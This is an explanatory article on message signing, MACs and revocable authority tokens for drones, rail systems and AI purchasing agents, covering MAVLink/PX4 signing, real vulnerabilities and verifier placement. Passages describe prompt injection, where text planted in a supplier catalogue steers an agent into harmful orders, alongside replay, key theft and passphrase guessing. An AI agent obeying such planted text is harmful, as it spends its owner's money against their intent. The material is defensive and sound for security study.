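# Signed Commands and Revocable Authority Tokens as Controls on Autonomous Systems

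## What a machine checks before it obeys a command

Signed commands and revocable authority tokens are security controls for autonomous systems, which are machines and programs that act for long stretches without a person at the controls. These systems still take outside instructions, such as a new destination for a drone, a new route for a robot or a purchase order for a software agent. Because the instructions travel over radio links and computer networks that other people can also use, the machine has to distinguish genuine orders from forged, outdated or unauthorised ones. Cryptography can establish where a message came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. The sender must also be entitled to give the order, under authority that someone has granted and can later withdraw.

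The component that checks a message and accepts or refuses it is the verifier. The person or service that grants authority is the issuer.

### A drone and a purchasing agent

A drone that delivers parcels from a depot might take its orders by radio from the operator's ground station, a computer with a radio attached. The two exchange messages in MAVLink, a compact message format for drones. According to MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, a command consists of an identifying number and up to seven parameters, including latitude, longitude and altitude if the command involves a place. The drone replies that it has accepted the command, is carrying it out, or has rejected it for a stated reason. Acceptance means only that the command is valid and the flight software will attempt it. If no reply arrives, the ground station sends the command again.

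The command travels inside a packet. MAVLink's *Protocol Overview* describes a packet with numbers identifying the sending system and component, the message type, up to 255 bytes of content, a checksum and, optionally, a 13-byte signature. Anyone with a suitable radio can send a packet with the ground station's number in the sender field.

The second example is an AI agent, a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. This one buys spare parts for a repair workshop, using online services to search suppliers' catalogues, compare prices, place orders and pay. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, discuss a similar agent that books a holiday. The agent may need no special permission to search the web, but it does to buy a flight. The user could type a card number and a budget into the agent's instructions,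 but the agent would then stay within the budget only as long as the model behaved reliably and nobody tricked it. South, Marro and colleagues propose that the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit.

### Keys, hashes, tags and certificates

A cryptographic key is a string of bits, normally random, that controls a calculation. Parties who share a secret key all hold the same string. With a key pair, the owner keeps a private key and hands out a matching public key, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

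A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, without using a key. Any change to the message almost certainly changes the value. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), estimates that finding two messages with the same value under SHA-256, a standard hash function, takes 2<sup>128</sup> operations on average, which is far more than any computer can carry out in practice.

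A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. A match shows that the message is unaltered and came from a holder of the key. A digital signature serves the same purpose but uses a pair of keys. The sender signs with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot create one. Someone who extracts a shared MAC key from a captured drone can therefore forge commands from the ground station, but could not do so with a public key. For this reason, Barker and Barker treat a MAC as evidence of who sent a message only if each pair of parties has its own key and nobody else knows it.

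A verifier must also know whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a name to a public key. A certification authority signs it after someone has confirmed the owner's identity. A verifier that already trusts the authority's public key uses it to check the certificate, then uses the owner's public key from the certificate to check the message. This arrangement helps a supplier with thousands of customers, but a drone with a single ground station can do without it because a technician can load the one key it needs by cable.

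Usage is loose in this field. What MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* calls a signature is in fact a MAC, since the drone and the ground station both store the same 32-byte secret key. The tag is

first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + header + content + checksum + link number + timestamp)

where the plus sign means "followed by". The term "signed command" covers commands with either kind of tag.

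### Why a checksum is not enough

Every MAVLink packet, signed or unsigned, carries a checksum. The sender runs a known formula over the bits of the packet and attaches the result, and the receiver runs the same formula and compares the results. A checksum can't replace a signature, but it detects errors from radio noise very well. Barker and Barker report that CRC-32, a common 32-bit checksum, catches every burst of errors spanning fewer than 32 bits and misses about one in four billion longer random bursts.

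The checksum does not stop a forger, because its formula contains no secret. Someone who changes the drone's destination can compute a new checksum, and the packet will pass the check. MAVLink starts its 16-bit checksum from a value derived from the message type's definition, but this only confirms that both ends use the same definition, and the definitions are public. Encrypting the packet does not necessarily help, because changing particular bits changes a CRC checksum predictably, and an attacker can sometimes correct the checksum without reading the contents. Barker and Barker note that an attack exploiting this kind of checksum broke at least one widely used wireless encryption protocol.

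NIST's glossary entry *Authentication code* defines a message authentication code (MAC) as a "keyed cryptographic checksum". Only someone who holds the key can compute a valid MAC, and the cryptographic function removes the predictable patterns that let an attacker adjust a plain checksum to match an altered message.

### Who sent it, and may they order it?

Authentication confirms who someone is. Authorisation, as South and colleagues define it, determines which actions that authenticated party may perform. The two are easy to confuse because authorisation usually follows authentication, as when a receptionist checks a visitor's papers and then hands over the key to one room.

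In ordinary business, commands fairly often carry valid credentials but lack authority. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper in which the company ChainIT describes its own payment-control system, mentions a finance director whose powers the firm has since amended, and a bank transfer to an account that changed after someone approved the invoice. The credentials are authentic in both cases. A software agent can likewise produce a valid signature while acting outside the purpose its owner gave it. The paper promotes a product, but these examples don't depend on it.

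The same gap is easier to see in the drone. MAVLink's rules for accepting a signed packet cover the tag and the timestamp, but not which orders a given sender may issue. A valid tag therefore shows only that someone with the key sent the message, and anyone who holds the key effectively has full authority unless the operator adds further controls. A ground station requests control of a vehicle in a separate step, using a dedicated MAVLink message.

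### Commands and tokens

A signed command is an order to perform one act, such as flying to a set of coordinates. An authority token is a data object, usually signed, that instead records what its holder may do, to what, and until when.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture Labs, describes a typical token for AI agents. The token identifies the agent, the party granting the authority and the service where it applies. It also sets limits, such as a spending budget, an expiry date, and whether the agent may read, write or pass on its authority. The workshop's purchasing agent might hold a token that allows it to buy motors and bearings from two named suppliers, for at most €400 an order, until 31 December. The agent presents the token with each order, and the supplier checks the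 order against it.

The choice between a token and a signed command depends largely on when a person should decide. With a token, the workshop manager decides once and the agent can then buy things at any hour, including things the manager hasn't seen and might not have approved. With a signed command, the manager approves the exact purchase but has to be available each time.

Some designs check both a general permission and a credential for the specific action. In Blackburn and colleagues' system, a standing record sets out what the agent may do in general, and each payment also needs a short-lived, single-use credential. That credential contains a hash of the transaction's details, including payer, payee, amount and currency, so any material change to the payment invalidates it. The credential is formally a permission, but it is so narrow that it functions much like a command.

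### The acceptance test

A full check before acting has five conditions, and failing any one of them is enough for refusal:

1. The tag is valid, so the message is unaltered and came from a holder of the right key.
2. The command is addressed to this system.
3. The command is fresh: the sender issued it recently, and the system has not accepted it before. This stops replay, in which an attacker records a valid command and sends it again.
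4. The sender's authority covers this action, on this target, within any limits.
5. That authority is still in force: it has not expired, and nobody has revoked it, that is, withdrawn it early.

The machine checks the tag first because, until the tag is verified, anyone could have written the address, the time and the sender's name. MAVLink therefore forbids a system to update its stored time from an incorrectly signed packet. Otherwise a forger could send one packet dated next year, and the drone would reject every genuine command after it as too old. Software may still discard a packet meant for another machine before computing the tag, since refusing early does no damage.

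Under MAVLink's routing rules, a system processes messages addressed to its own system number and also broadcasts, which have no target or a target of zero. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, follows the same rule. Systems also forward packets meant for others, even packets they cannot authenticate, and the recipient checks them.

Suppose our drone is number 7 and its operator has gone beyond basic MAVLink signing by giving each party its own key and storing a table on board of what each may order. The depot sends a command to divert to another landing point three kilometres away. The drone recomputes the tag with the depot's key and gets a match, and the target number is 7. MAVLink requires a packet's timestamp to be no older than that of the previous packet on the same link and no more than a minute behind the drone's own clock. This timestamp is two seconds old and later than the previous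 one, so it passes. The table allows the depot to change destinations within ten kilometres. The depot's authority runs to the end of the month and there is no revocation on file, so the drone accepts the command and turns.

A minute later, a maintenance contractor's laptop sends the same type of command with different coordinates. The contractor has a genuine key, so the tag is valid. The target is again 7, and the timestamp is one second old. But under the table's rules, the contractor may run motor tests on the ground and download logs, but not set destinations. The drone therefore refuses the command without needing to check when the contractor's authority expires.

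If the depot and the laptop shared one key and the table did not exist, a drone following MAVLink's published rules would accept both commands. It could not tell the two senders apart, because anyone with the key can put any sender number in a message and compute a valid tag for it. The protocol allows an implementation to store several keys, but MAVLink's own C and Python libraries support only one per link.

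### Where the verifier sits

The drone's verifier belongs on board, between the radio and the flight software, because the drone carries out the command and may be out of reach of any server when it arrives. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* describes such a verifier in PX4, another open-source autopilot. When signing is on and enforced on every link, the software rejects unsigned and wrongly signed messages, except for three types that it always accepts: radio status, positions of nearby aircraft, and collision warnings. The equipment that sends these may not support signing. These messages are reports rather than orders, but a false one could presumably mislead a drone that steers away from reported traffic. Signing does not encrypt messages, so eavesdroppers can still read them.

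The more serious weakness is in the settings. PX4 ships with signing off, and it accepts everything until the operator both turns signing on and loads a key.

The purchasing agent needs a different arrangement because its AI model is a poor place to check signatures. Verifying a signature requires an exact calculation over every bit of a message, and a language model does not perform that calculation by reading the message. If a supplier's web page includes the line "signed by the purchasing department, verification passed", the model cannot determine from those words whether the claim is true. The model can call a program to verify the signature, but the program offers protection only if a failed check blocks the action regardless of the model's output.

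The usual proposal is therefore to place the verifier at the service that carries out the action, or at a gateway, a separate program that the agent's requests must pass through. In Subramanian and Sengupta's design, the service checks the identities of the agent and the user and compares the request with the token's limits before acting. The private keys stay in a separate module, outside the context window, the text the model works on. They aim to contain prompt injection, where someone plants text in material the model reads to change its behaviour. They report no test of the design against attackers, and they list remaining risks, including that signed proofs of identity may still pass through the model's context. Blackburn and colleagues draw a similar boundary. The model may reason, gather evidence and propose a payment, but conventional software with fixed rules decides whether to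 release it.

Text planted in a catalogue might persuade the workshop's model to order fifty motors, but the supplier's verifier would refuse the order because the price exceeds the token's €400 limit. The verifier would still accept an order for one unsuitable motor at €300.

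## Who might misuse a command link, and what the checks assume

A threat model sets out what the defender wants to prevent and what an attacker can and cannot do. On a command link, the defender wants the machine to act only on orders that a party with current authority recently issued to it. The attacker is assumed to control the whole channel between sender and verifier, and can read, record, alter, delay or block any message and send new ones, but cannot compute a valid tag without the key. That limit does not stop attackers who steal a key, already hold one, or get around the verifier.

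An attacker can also block good commands by jamming the link, which means drowning out its signal with radio noise. A verifier that refuses bad commands still cannot deliver the jammed ones.

### Six attackers

| Attacker | What they can do | Check that stops them | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a transmitter | Send any message under any name, without a key | Valid tag | Jamming, and any message type the verifier accepts unsigned |
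| Someone who records, delays or jams messages | Resend genuine commands, hold them back or block them | Freshness, for old commands | Jamming, and delays shorter than the freshness limit |
| Thief of a key or token | Act as its owner | None, until someone revokes the token or replaces the key | Everything the owner may do |
| Former operator | Use a genuine key after their authority has ended | Authority still in force | Everything, if the verifier keeps no record of who has left |
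| Someone who plants text for an AI agent | Lead the agent to make a harmful request itself | Limits on the agent's authority, for requests that exceed them | Harmful requests within the limits |
| Someone who controls the verifier | Skip or rewrite the checks | None | Everything |

Outsiders are the easiest of these to stop, but they still succeed because some machines never check a tag. Elecbrakes sells trailer-mounted controllers that apply the trailer's brakes in proportion to the towing vehicle's braking. Element Digital's *Brake Check* (2026) describes how any phone in Bluetooth range could apply those brakes at any force by sending four bytes, without pairing or a PIN. One of the two researchers became suspicious when his own remote control connected to a stranger's trailer on the highway. Neither could read the decompiled phone app, so they had the AI model Claude do most of that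 work, which suggests that an outsider now needs less specialist skill. Elecbrakes fixed its two current models within seven weeks of the report, but an older model had no fix when the researchers published in November 2026. The company knows of no damage or injury.

Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that on 5 April 2026 an outsider, a university student, loaded the high-speed railway's settings into a handheld radio, guessed an identity number and sent a general alarm (張, 2026, *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年*). The control centre's computer automatically relayed the alarm to nearby drivers. Four of them made emergency stops by hand, and the trains lost 48 minutes in total. A guessable identity number does not authenticate the sender, and neither does the sender field in an unsigned MAVLink packet. The railway has since added encrypted identity verification and a system that detects radios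 registering from another location, according to SETN's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵：已改善*.

An attacker who records a signed command already has a valid tag, so only the freshness check can catch the copy. Short delays are harder to catch. Under MAVLink's one-minute limit, an attacker can hold back a command for forty seconds and it will still pass if no later packet has arrived on the same link.

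Someone who breaks into a ground station can often use its signing key without taking it, and the machine then receives correctly signed commands from the expected sender. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues) compiles more than 200 publicly reported satellite incidents from 1962 to 2026 and finds that break-ins to ground systems have become more common. Not all of these break-ins reach the equipment that issues commands, but the trend is a reason to protect the sender as carefully as the link.

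The former operator causes the most trouble when everyone shares one key. PX4 uses a single key for the drone, its ground stations and any attached computer or camera, and has no automatic way to replace it. When a contractor leaves, a technician has to load a new key on every remaining device. Until then, the contractor can still send any command. PX4 also doesn't allow key changes while the vehicle is armed (its motors are enabled), so an operator who discovers the problem during a flight can't shut the contractor out until the drone lands.

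Someone who plants text for an AI agent to read does not need to touch the command link, because the agent makes the request with its own genuine token.

Anyone who controls the verifier can defeat every check. On a PX4 drone, this can be quite easy for someone with physical access, because removing the memory card that holds the key turns signing off. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* also warns that an exposed debug port, a connector for testing the circuit board, lets someone replace all of the drone's software.

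### What every guarantee rests on

The checks work only if the keys are secret, the issuer is honest, the verifier has a usable clock or counter, and every action passes through the verifier. The software must also carry out the checks correctly. According to PX4, the signing protocol was audited when it was drafted, but PX4's own implementation has not been audited.

Signature checks assume that the signing key stays secret. PX4 keeps the key in a file on the memory card, and anyone who has the card can read it. A visitor could copy the file, put the card back and later command the drone from a laptop. The drone would accept these commands because their tags would be valid and their timestamps current.

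**The checks assume an honest issuer.** The verifier accepts commands from anyone the issuer has authorised, so a dishonest manager can sign a purchasing token for an accomplice and the supplier will honour it. A stranger can sometimes become the issuer. PX4 accepts the first key over any link without a signature, because no earlier key exists to check it against, so a stranger who reaches a new drone before its owner has loaded a key can install their own. The checks then work as designed, but the drone accepts the stranger's commands and rejects the owner's ground station. To recover, the owner has to delete the key file from the memory card. An earlier version of PX4's instructions allowed key loading only over a USB cable. The current advice is to load the first key over a trusted connection before the drone uses an untrusted one.

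The check against replayed commands assumes that the drone has a usable clock or counter. PX4 saves the time to the memory card when someone loads a key and again at an orderly shutdown. But most people turn a drone off by pulling out the battery, so it usually restarts with the time of the last key loading. Suppose a technician loaded the key in March and an attacker recorded a take-off command in June. If the drone restarts in July with March as its stored time, the June command looks new, and the drone may accept it unless a genuine packet or another time source has already corrected the clock.

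**Complete mediation** is the condition that every action passes through the verifier. MAVLink lets each system choose which unsigned packets to accept but requires it to reject all other unsigned packets, since signing otherwise brings no benefit. The workshop's purchasing agent would break the condition if it also had the password to a supplier's website. It could then place a €4,000 order there, and the verifier would never check the order against the €400 limit in the agent's token.

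The Bendix EC80, a truck brake controller, let anyone on the data line to the trailer send commands to the brakes, according to Laskov (2026) in *Hacking the brakes on school buses & heavy trucks*, which summarises work by the security researcher Ben Gardiner. The brake controls should have been isolated from that line, with only a status signal from the anti-lock brakes allowed through, but the isolation was missing. *Ben Gardiner on Hacking Truck Brake Controllers* (Mimoso) reports that a safety recall for software defects also repaired critical security flaws in the controller.

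Complete mediation has to cover some reports as well as orders. PX4's hardening guide lists a false battery report among the ways to make an unprotected drone land. The report contains no command, but the flight software lands the drone when the battery appears nearly empty. With signing on, PX4 rejects a battery report that lacks a valid tag. It still accepts unsigned radio-status messages and heartbeats, which devices send regularly to show that they are present. The current version accepts unsigned traffic and collision warnings only on a link the operator set up for a traffic receiver.

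### Train brakes with only a checksum

American freight trains carry a radio device on the last car that reports conditions there and applies the rear brakes on command from a matching unit in the locomotive. In July 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of a security flaw in this link, listed as CVE-2025-1727 in a public catalogue of such flaws.

CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* explains that the protocol's packets rely on a BCH checksum. BCH is a family of error-correcting codes, and computing the checksum requires no secret. Anyone who knows the format can therefore build a valid packet with a software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer. A forged brake command could stop the train suddenly or cause the brakes to fail. The flaw affects every version of the protocol, and CISA rated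 its severity as high, scoring it 8.1 out of 10 on version 3 of the standard severity scale and 7.2 on version 4.

The industry had known about the flaw for about twenty years. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, found it in 2012 and later learned that someone had reported it to the Association of American Railroads in 2005. He says the association wanted proof from real trains, which was hard to provide safely. When the *Boston Review* published an article based on his findings in 2016, the association called it inaccurate. Eric Reuter found the flaw independently in 2018 and presented it at the DEF CON security conference. Smith submitted it again in 2024, which led to a public advisory.

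Smith and CISA disagree mostly about the scale of the danger. Smith claims that equipment costing less than $500 could control a train's brakes from very far away, and that an attacker could shut down the national railway system. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, replied that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment, which makes widespread attacks less feasible. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, points out that the attacker must be within radio range and cannot attack over the internet. None of them denies that a forged packet works, and smaller disruptions are plausible. In Poland in 2023, attackers disrupted 20 trains by broadcasting a stop command on a known, unencrypted frequency.

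The association has chosen a replacement, the IEEE 802.16t radio standard. About 70,000 systems need updating, starting in 2026, according to GuruFocus' *Association of American Railroads Selects dot16 Protocol Pioneered by Ondas Networks* (2025), which carries the supplier's announcement. SecurityWeek divides these into roughly 25,000 units in locomotives and 45,000 at the ends of trains. Smith expects the change to take five to seven years and cost $7–10 billion, according to CyberInsider's *CISA warns of 12-year-old flaw that could halt trains across the US*. That is at least $100,000 per device, which seems high for radio equipment alone.

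CISA's advisory, last revised in September 2025, lists no known public exploitation. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-1727* (2025), a page that collects records from several databases, includes a conflicting listing from a service named KEVIntel, which marks the flaw as exploited since 16 July 2025, with 70% confidence. The listing's date is six days after CISA first published the advisory, and the same page still shows CISA's own assessment as "none". The KEVIntel listing is weak evidence of an attack because it names no train, place or attacker.

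### A drone that accepted unsigned commands

Unlike the train system, PX4 already had the missing check, message signing, but it was off by default. CISA published the flaw as CVE-2026-1579 on 31 March 2026. According to the CVE Program's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), PX4 accepts messages from anyone when signing is off, and one of these, SERIAL_CONTROL, opens a shell, a text interface for running commands directly on the drone's computer. The flaw scored 9.8 on version 3 of the severity scale and 9.3 on version 4, both "critical".

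The record lists only a simulator build of version 1.16.0 as affected, but PX4's hardening guide describes the same default for the autopilot in general. On an unprotected link, an attacker within range could delete files, replace the mission, switch off the motors or trigger the function that deliberately crashes the drone to end a flight. PX4 calls the open default "intentional for development and testing" and makes the companies that build drones with its software responsible for securing them. In the current version, loading a key turns signing on, without the separate setting that earlier versions required.

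CISA knew of no public exploitation when it issued its *PX4 Autopilot* advisory (2026). GCVE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), a copy of the vulnerability record with data from as late as October 2026, still lists exploitation as "none", but that assessment dates from 31 March. The absence of reports is only mildly reassuring, because an unprotected drone cannot distinguish a forged command from a genuine one, so an owner might easily mistake a successful attack for a malfunction.

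### Why operators leave signing off

Compatibility is one reason. Once a PX4 drone has a key, every device that sends it commands needs the same key, and the autopilot stops forwarding unsigned messages between devices, apart from the few exceptions. An older camera or display that can't handle signed packets may stop working. For years PX4 users also had little choice. John noted in *Message Signing In PX4*, a question on the project's forum, that one proposal to add signing had been open since 2021. A developer replied that there were probably better ways to secure the connection.

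Industrial operators have had secure versions of their protocols since the early 2000s and often don't use them either. CISA interviewed operators in water, transport, energy, chemicals and food, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the results. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run physical equipment.) Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component itself did, not counting licences and staff training. Many operators also assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace, although signing alone leaves messages readable. Others worried about speed. Some protection messages in electrical systems must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and an old device may be too slow to compute a tag in that time.

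Operators also fear locking themselves out. Some people CISA interviewed worried that an expired certificate would cause equipment to drop a critical safety message, and considered ignoring expiry dates at first. This keeps the equipment running but removes the check that would stop a former operator with an expired certificate. PX4 owners face a similar risk if they lose the signing key, because no radio command can restore access. Someone has to physically reach the drone and delete the key file or reinstall the software. PX4's developers chose this deliberately, since an attacker could also use any remote recovery method.

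A drone can be protected against forged radio commands even with MAVLink signing off. PX4's guide treats signing as optional if the radio link has authenticated encryption, which hides messages and detects forged ones. But that encryption protects only the radio link. If the drone also carries a computer with its own mobile connection, an attacker who gets into that computer can send unsigned commands to the autopilot from inside the drone.

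## How a signature shows who sent a command and what it says

Encryption on a radio link protects a command only on that link, and many commands travel further. A 5G network, for example, encrypts traffic between a device and its base station, which decrypts the traffic before passing it on. In *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on a simulated 5G network by giving an attacker control of the base station serving the ground station. The attacker rewrote navigation commands, and the simulated drone followed the altered course despite a checksum, while the session looked normal at the ground station.

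Encrypting the next stretch of the route didn't help either, because the attacker altered the commands before that encryption began. MAVLink's message signing stopped the altered commands because the base station had no key to sign them with. Commands took about 19–20 milliseconds to arrive with or without signing. Sonaglio and colleagues used scripts instead of a full autopilot and did not study how someone would take over a base station, so their result is little evidence of how likely the attack is.

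### The thirteen added bytes

PX4 and ArduPilot both use MAVLink as their common interface for operators, according to *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026). Signing exists only in version 2 of the protocol. The sender sets one bit in the packet's header to mark it as signed and adds 13 bytes at the end:

| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Link number | 8 bits | The channel that carries the packet, such as Wi-Fi or a telemetry radio |
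| Timestamp | 48 bits | Time since 1 January 2015, in steps of 10 microseconds |
| Tag | 48 bits | The shortened hash described below |

The tag is the first 48 bits of the SHA-256 hash of the secret key followed by the rest of the packet.

*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) calls this tag an HMAC, but HMAC is a different construction that hashes twice and mixes in the key each time. A single hash is weaker because anyone who sees all 256 bits of the result can add data to the end of the message and compute the hash of the longer message without the key. MAVLink sends only 48 bits, so an attacker would have to guess the other 208.

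### Guessing a tag

There are 2<sup>48</sup> possible tags, or about 281 trillion, so a random tag has a 1 in 2<sup>48</sup> chance of passing. An attacker who sends 1,000 packets a second with random tags will need, on average:

2<sup>48</sup> ÷ 1,000 per second ≈ 2.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds ≈ 8,900 years

An attacker who keeps sending the same packet and never repeats a tag halves the average to about 4,500 years.

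Most telemetry radios couldn't carry 1,000 attempts a second. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* gives their usual data rates as 19.2 to 250 kilobits per second. A typical command takes about 54 bytes with its signature, so even the fastest of these radios would carry fewer than 600 a second. On a faster network that carried a million packets a second, the average time to a correct guess would fall to about nine years, but the drone would have to process that flood the whole time. Forty-eight bits is short for a cryptographic tag, but it is enough here because the attacker has to send every guess to the drone.

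### Guessing a passphrase

Guessing the key can be much quicker. MAVLink lets a ground station create the key by running a typed passphrase through SHA-256, and an older version of MAVLink's guide suggested every ground station support this. The key always has 256 bits, but an attacker only has to try the passphrases people are likely to choose.

The attacker needs just one recorded packet to test guesses at the passphrase. They hash a likely passphrase to get a key, use that key to compute a tag for the packet, and compare the result with the packet's real tag. If the two match, the key is almost certainly correct. The attacker does all of this on their own computer, so the drone can't detect or slow the guessing.

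A computer with one modern graphics card can realistically test a billion passphrases a second. At that rate, it could try all 26<sup>8</sup> combinations of eight random lowercase letters, about 209 billion, in three and a half minutes. For six words chosen at random from a list of 7,776, trying every combination would take about seven million years. MAVLink's method uses neither a deliberately slow hash function, which would make each guess take longer, nor a random value mixed into each drone's key, which would stop an attacker from reusing the same guesses against many drones.

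Du (2024), in *Some Vulnerabilities about MAVLink Protocol v2.0*, reported to the protocol's developers that simple passphrases were easy to guess, but had not yet tested complex ones. The developers accepted the point but considered it a matter for ground station software. Mission Planner, one such program, accepted any passphrase, and its maintainer agreed that a strength indicator would be an improvement. A randomly generated key avoids the problem, and nobody has to remember it because the ground station can send it to the drone over a USB cable.

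### Which key holder gave the order?

Even a strong key can't identify the sender if several devices share it.

This matters most after an accident. Suppose the drone's log contains a correctly tagged order to land on a road. The depot, the contractor's laptop and the drone's onboard computer all have the key, so any of them could have produced the tag. If only the depot and the drone shared the key, that would rule out the contractor, but the depot could still argue that someone with access to the drone had forged the entry.

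With digital signatures, only the depot has the private key, so if it denies sending the landing order, an investigator can check the signature and use it as evidence against the depot. This property is called non-repudiation, and *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025), a survey of drone security, lists it among the benefits of digital signatures. The depot could still claim that someone stole its private key, so the strength of the evidence depends on how well the key was protected.

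### What digital signatures cost

Digital signatures take up more space than MACs and usually need more computation. *TBRD* (Veara, Moy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on the ESP32-S3, a small chip from a family common in drone identification transmitters. Computing a 32-byte MAC for a 100-byte message took 10 milliseconds. A digital signature of similar strength took 1.2 seconds to compute and was 139 bytes long. The chip also drew more power while signing, so each signature used about 200 times as much energy as a MAC.

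This comparison probably overstates the time signatures add to commands. Veara and colleagues used an unusually long 512-bit key to match the strength of the MAC. They also measured signing, whereas a drone that receives commands only has to check signatures. *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025), where "MAC" means medium access control, reports that a similar chip checked a 64-byte signature in 3.5 milliseconds. The shorter signature alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the software probably matters a lot too.

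The delay caused by a tag's size is harder to avoid on a slow radio. The table shows how much sending time each kind of tag adds at 19.2 kilobits per second. Ed25519 is a widely used digital signature. ML-DSA-87 is a newer standard designed to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually work out the private keys behind today's common signatures.

| Tag | Length | Added sending time |
|---|---|---|
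| MAVLink's shortened tag | 6 bytes | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Full SHA-256 MAC | 32 bytes | 13 milliseconds |
| Ed25519 signature | 64 bytes | 27 milliseconds |
| Signature in Veara and colleagues' test | 139 bytes | 58 milliseconds |
| ML-DSA-87 signature | 4,627 bytes | 1.9 seconds |

A relay can also remove the signature from a command. In the forum thread *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a developer describes attaching an ML-DSA-87 signature to the end of a 41-byte drone command and sending it through MAVProxy, a program that relays MAVLink messages. MAVProxy received 4,668 bytes and forwarded 41, because it rebuilt the packet from the fields it recognised and dropped the rest without an error message. The developer now sends the signature in separate MAVLink messages, which relays forward.

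Another user in the thread objected that adding four kilobytes to every message would be unworkable in most cases. The developer agreed, and uses digital signatures only for critical commands, such as starting the motors or changing the route, while every packet carries a MAC. This division seems sensible, because the MAC is enough for the drone to reject a forgery in flight, and the signature can later prove who gave an important order.

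MAVLink's developers considered public-key cryptography before settling on the present design. An ArduPilot developer told Du that the main obstacles were limited hardware and poor connections. In 2024, most of the new boards ArduPilot supported still used a processor released in 2011.

### Releasing the key afterwards

TESLA, a method for authenticating broadcasts, needs neither a shared key nor a digital signature on every message. Veara and colleagues apply it to Remote ID, the identity and position reports that US rules require many drones to broadcast. Before the flight, the pilot's phone picks a random value and hashes it repeatedly to make a chain of keys. The drone uses these keys in reverse order, one per second. Receivers get the end of the chain from a trusted server, so they can check that a key belongs to the chain but can't work out the next one.

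The drone tags each message with a key that is still secret and releases that key a second later. The receiver stores the message until the key arrives, then checks the tag. Anyone can forge a tag once the key is public, but the receiver rejects messages that use a key already released. The authentication data takes 68 bytes, about half as much as the digital signature in Veara and colleagues' test.

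The one-second wait is a serious drawback for commands, especially emergency stops. TESLA also can't settle a later dispute over who gave an order, because by then everyone has the key.

### What the tag has to cover

A tag protects only the data used to compute it. For a command, that data should include the target, the parameters, the time and any context needed to interpret the rest.

If the tag left out the target, an attacker could take an order for drone 7 to land and send it to drone 8 whenever the two shared a key. If it left out the parameters, the attacker could change the coordinates. If it left out the time, an old command would look the same as a new one.

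The context that gives a command its meaning is easier to overlook. In Sonaglio and colleagues' attack, the attacker rewrote navigation commands as displacements from the drone's current position. A point 100 metres north of the depot is different from a point 100 metres north of a drone already in flight, so the tag has to cover the field that sets the starting point. A payment's tag has to cover the currency for the same reason, since 400 euros is worth far more than 400 yen.

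MAVLink hashes the whole packet, which avoids having to choose among these fields. Web requests are harder to protect this way because HTTP, the protocol that carries them, lets servers along the route reorder fields or add their own. A signature over every byte would often fail even when nobody had attacked the request. The usual web encryption, TLS, covers only one connection at a time, and a request may pass through several.

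The web standard *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign. The sender lists them in a field called Signature-Input and signs a text made up of those parts and the list. The verifier rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature. The standard allows either a digital signature or a MAC.

### A change the signature misses

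wolfSSL's *Signing the Agentic Web*, a blog post by a company that sells cryptographic software, gives an example of a request signed by an AI agent. The signature covers the method (the type of request), the server's name, the path and a hash of the body. It doesn't cover the query, the part of a web address after a question mark.

Suppose the workshop's purchasing agent signs the same four parts and sends its order to an address ending in "?quantity=5". A compromised gateway on the way to the supplier changes the 5 to 50. The supplier rebuilds the signed text from the method, server name, path and body hash. None of these has changed, so the signature is valid and the supplier ships fifty bearings. wolfSSL's example has no query, but an attacker could add one without invalidating the signature, which would matter if the service acted on it.

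The workshop could prevent this by signing the query too. Backman and colleagues recommend signing as much of the message as possible and trusting only the signed parts. A verifier can also remove sensitive unsigned parts before processing the request.

The standard provides no way to sign the body directly, so the sender puts a hash of the body in a field called Content-Digest and signs that field. The supplier must verify the signature, hash the body it received, and compare that hash with the one in the field. If the supplier skips the comparison, an attacker can replace the entire order and leave the old hash in place.

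The verifier also has to decide in advance what it will accept. A signature that covered no part of the message would be valid on any message, so Backman and colleagues require each application to specify which parts senders must sign. The application must also specify which algorithms are permitted. Otherwise an attacker might label a message as carrying a MAC when the verifier expects a digital signature. A verifier that trusted this label would use the sender's public key as the secret MAC key, and the attacker, who also has the public key, could forge a matching tag. Developers who test only with valid signatures can also miss a simpler fault, in which the verifier ignores the result of the check.

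### Messages accepted without a tag

PX4 exempts some messages from signing for safety reasons. A drone that ignored unsigned messages from its traffic receiver, which picks up aircraft positions, might fly into another aircraft.

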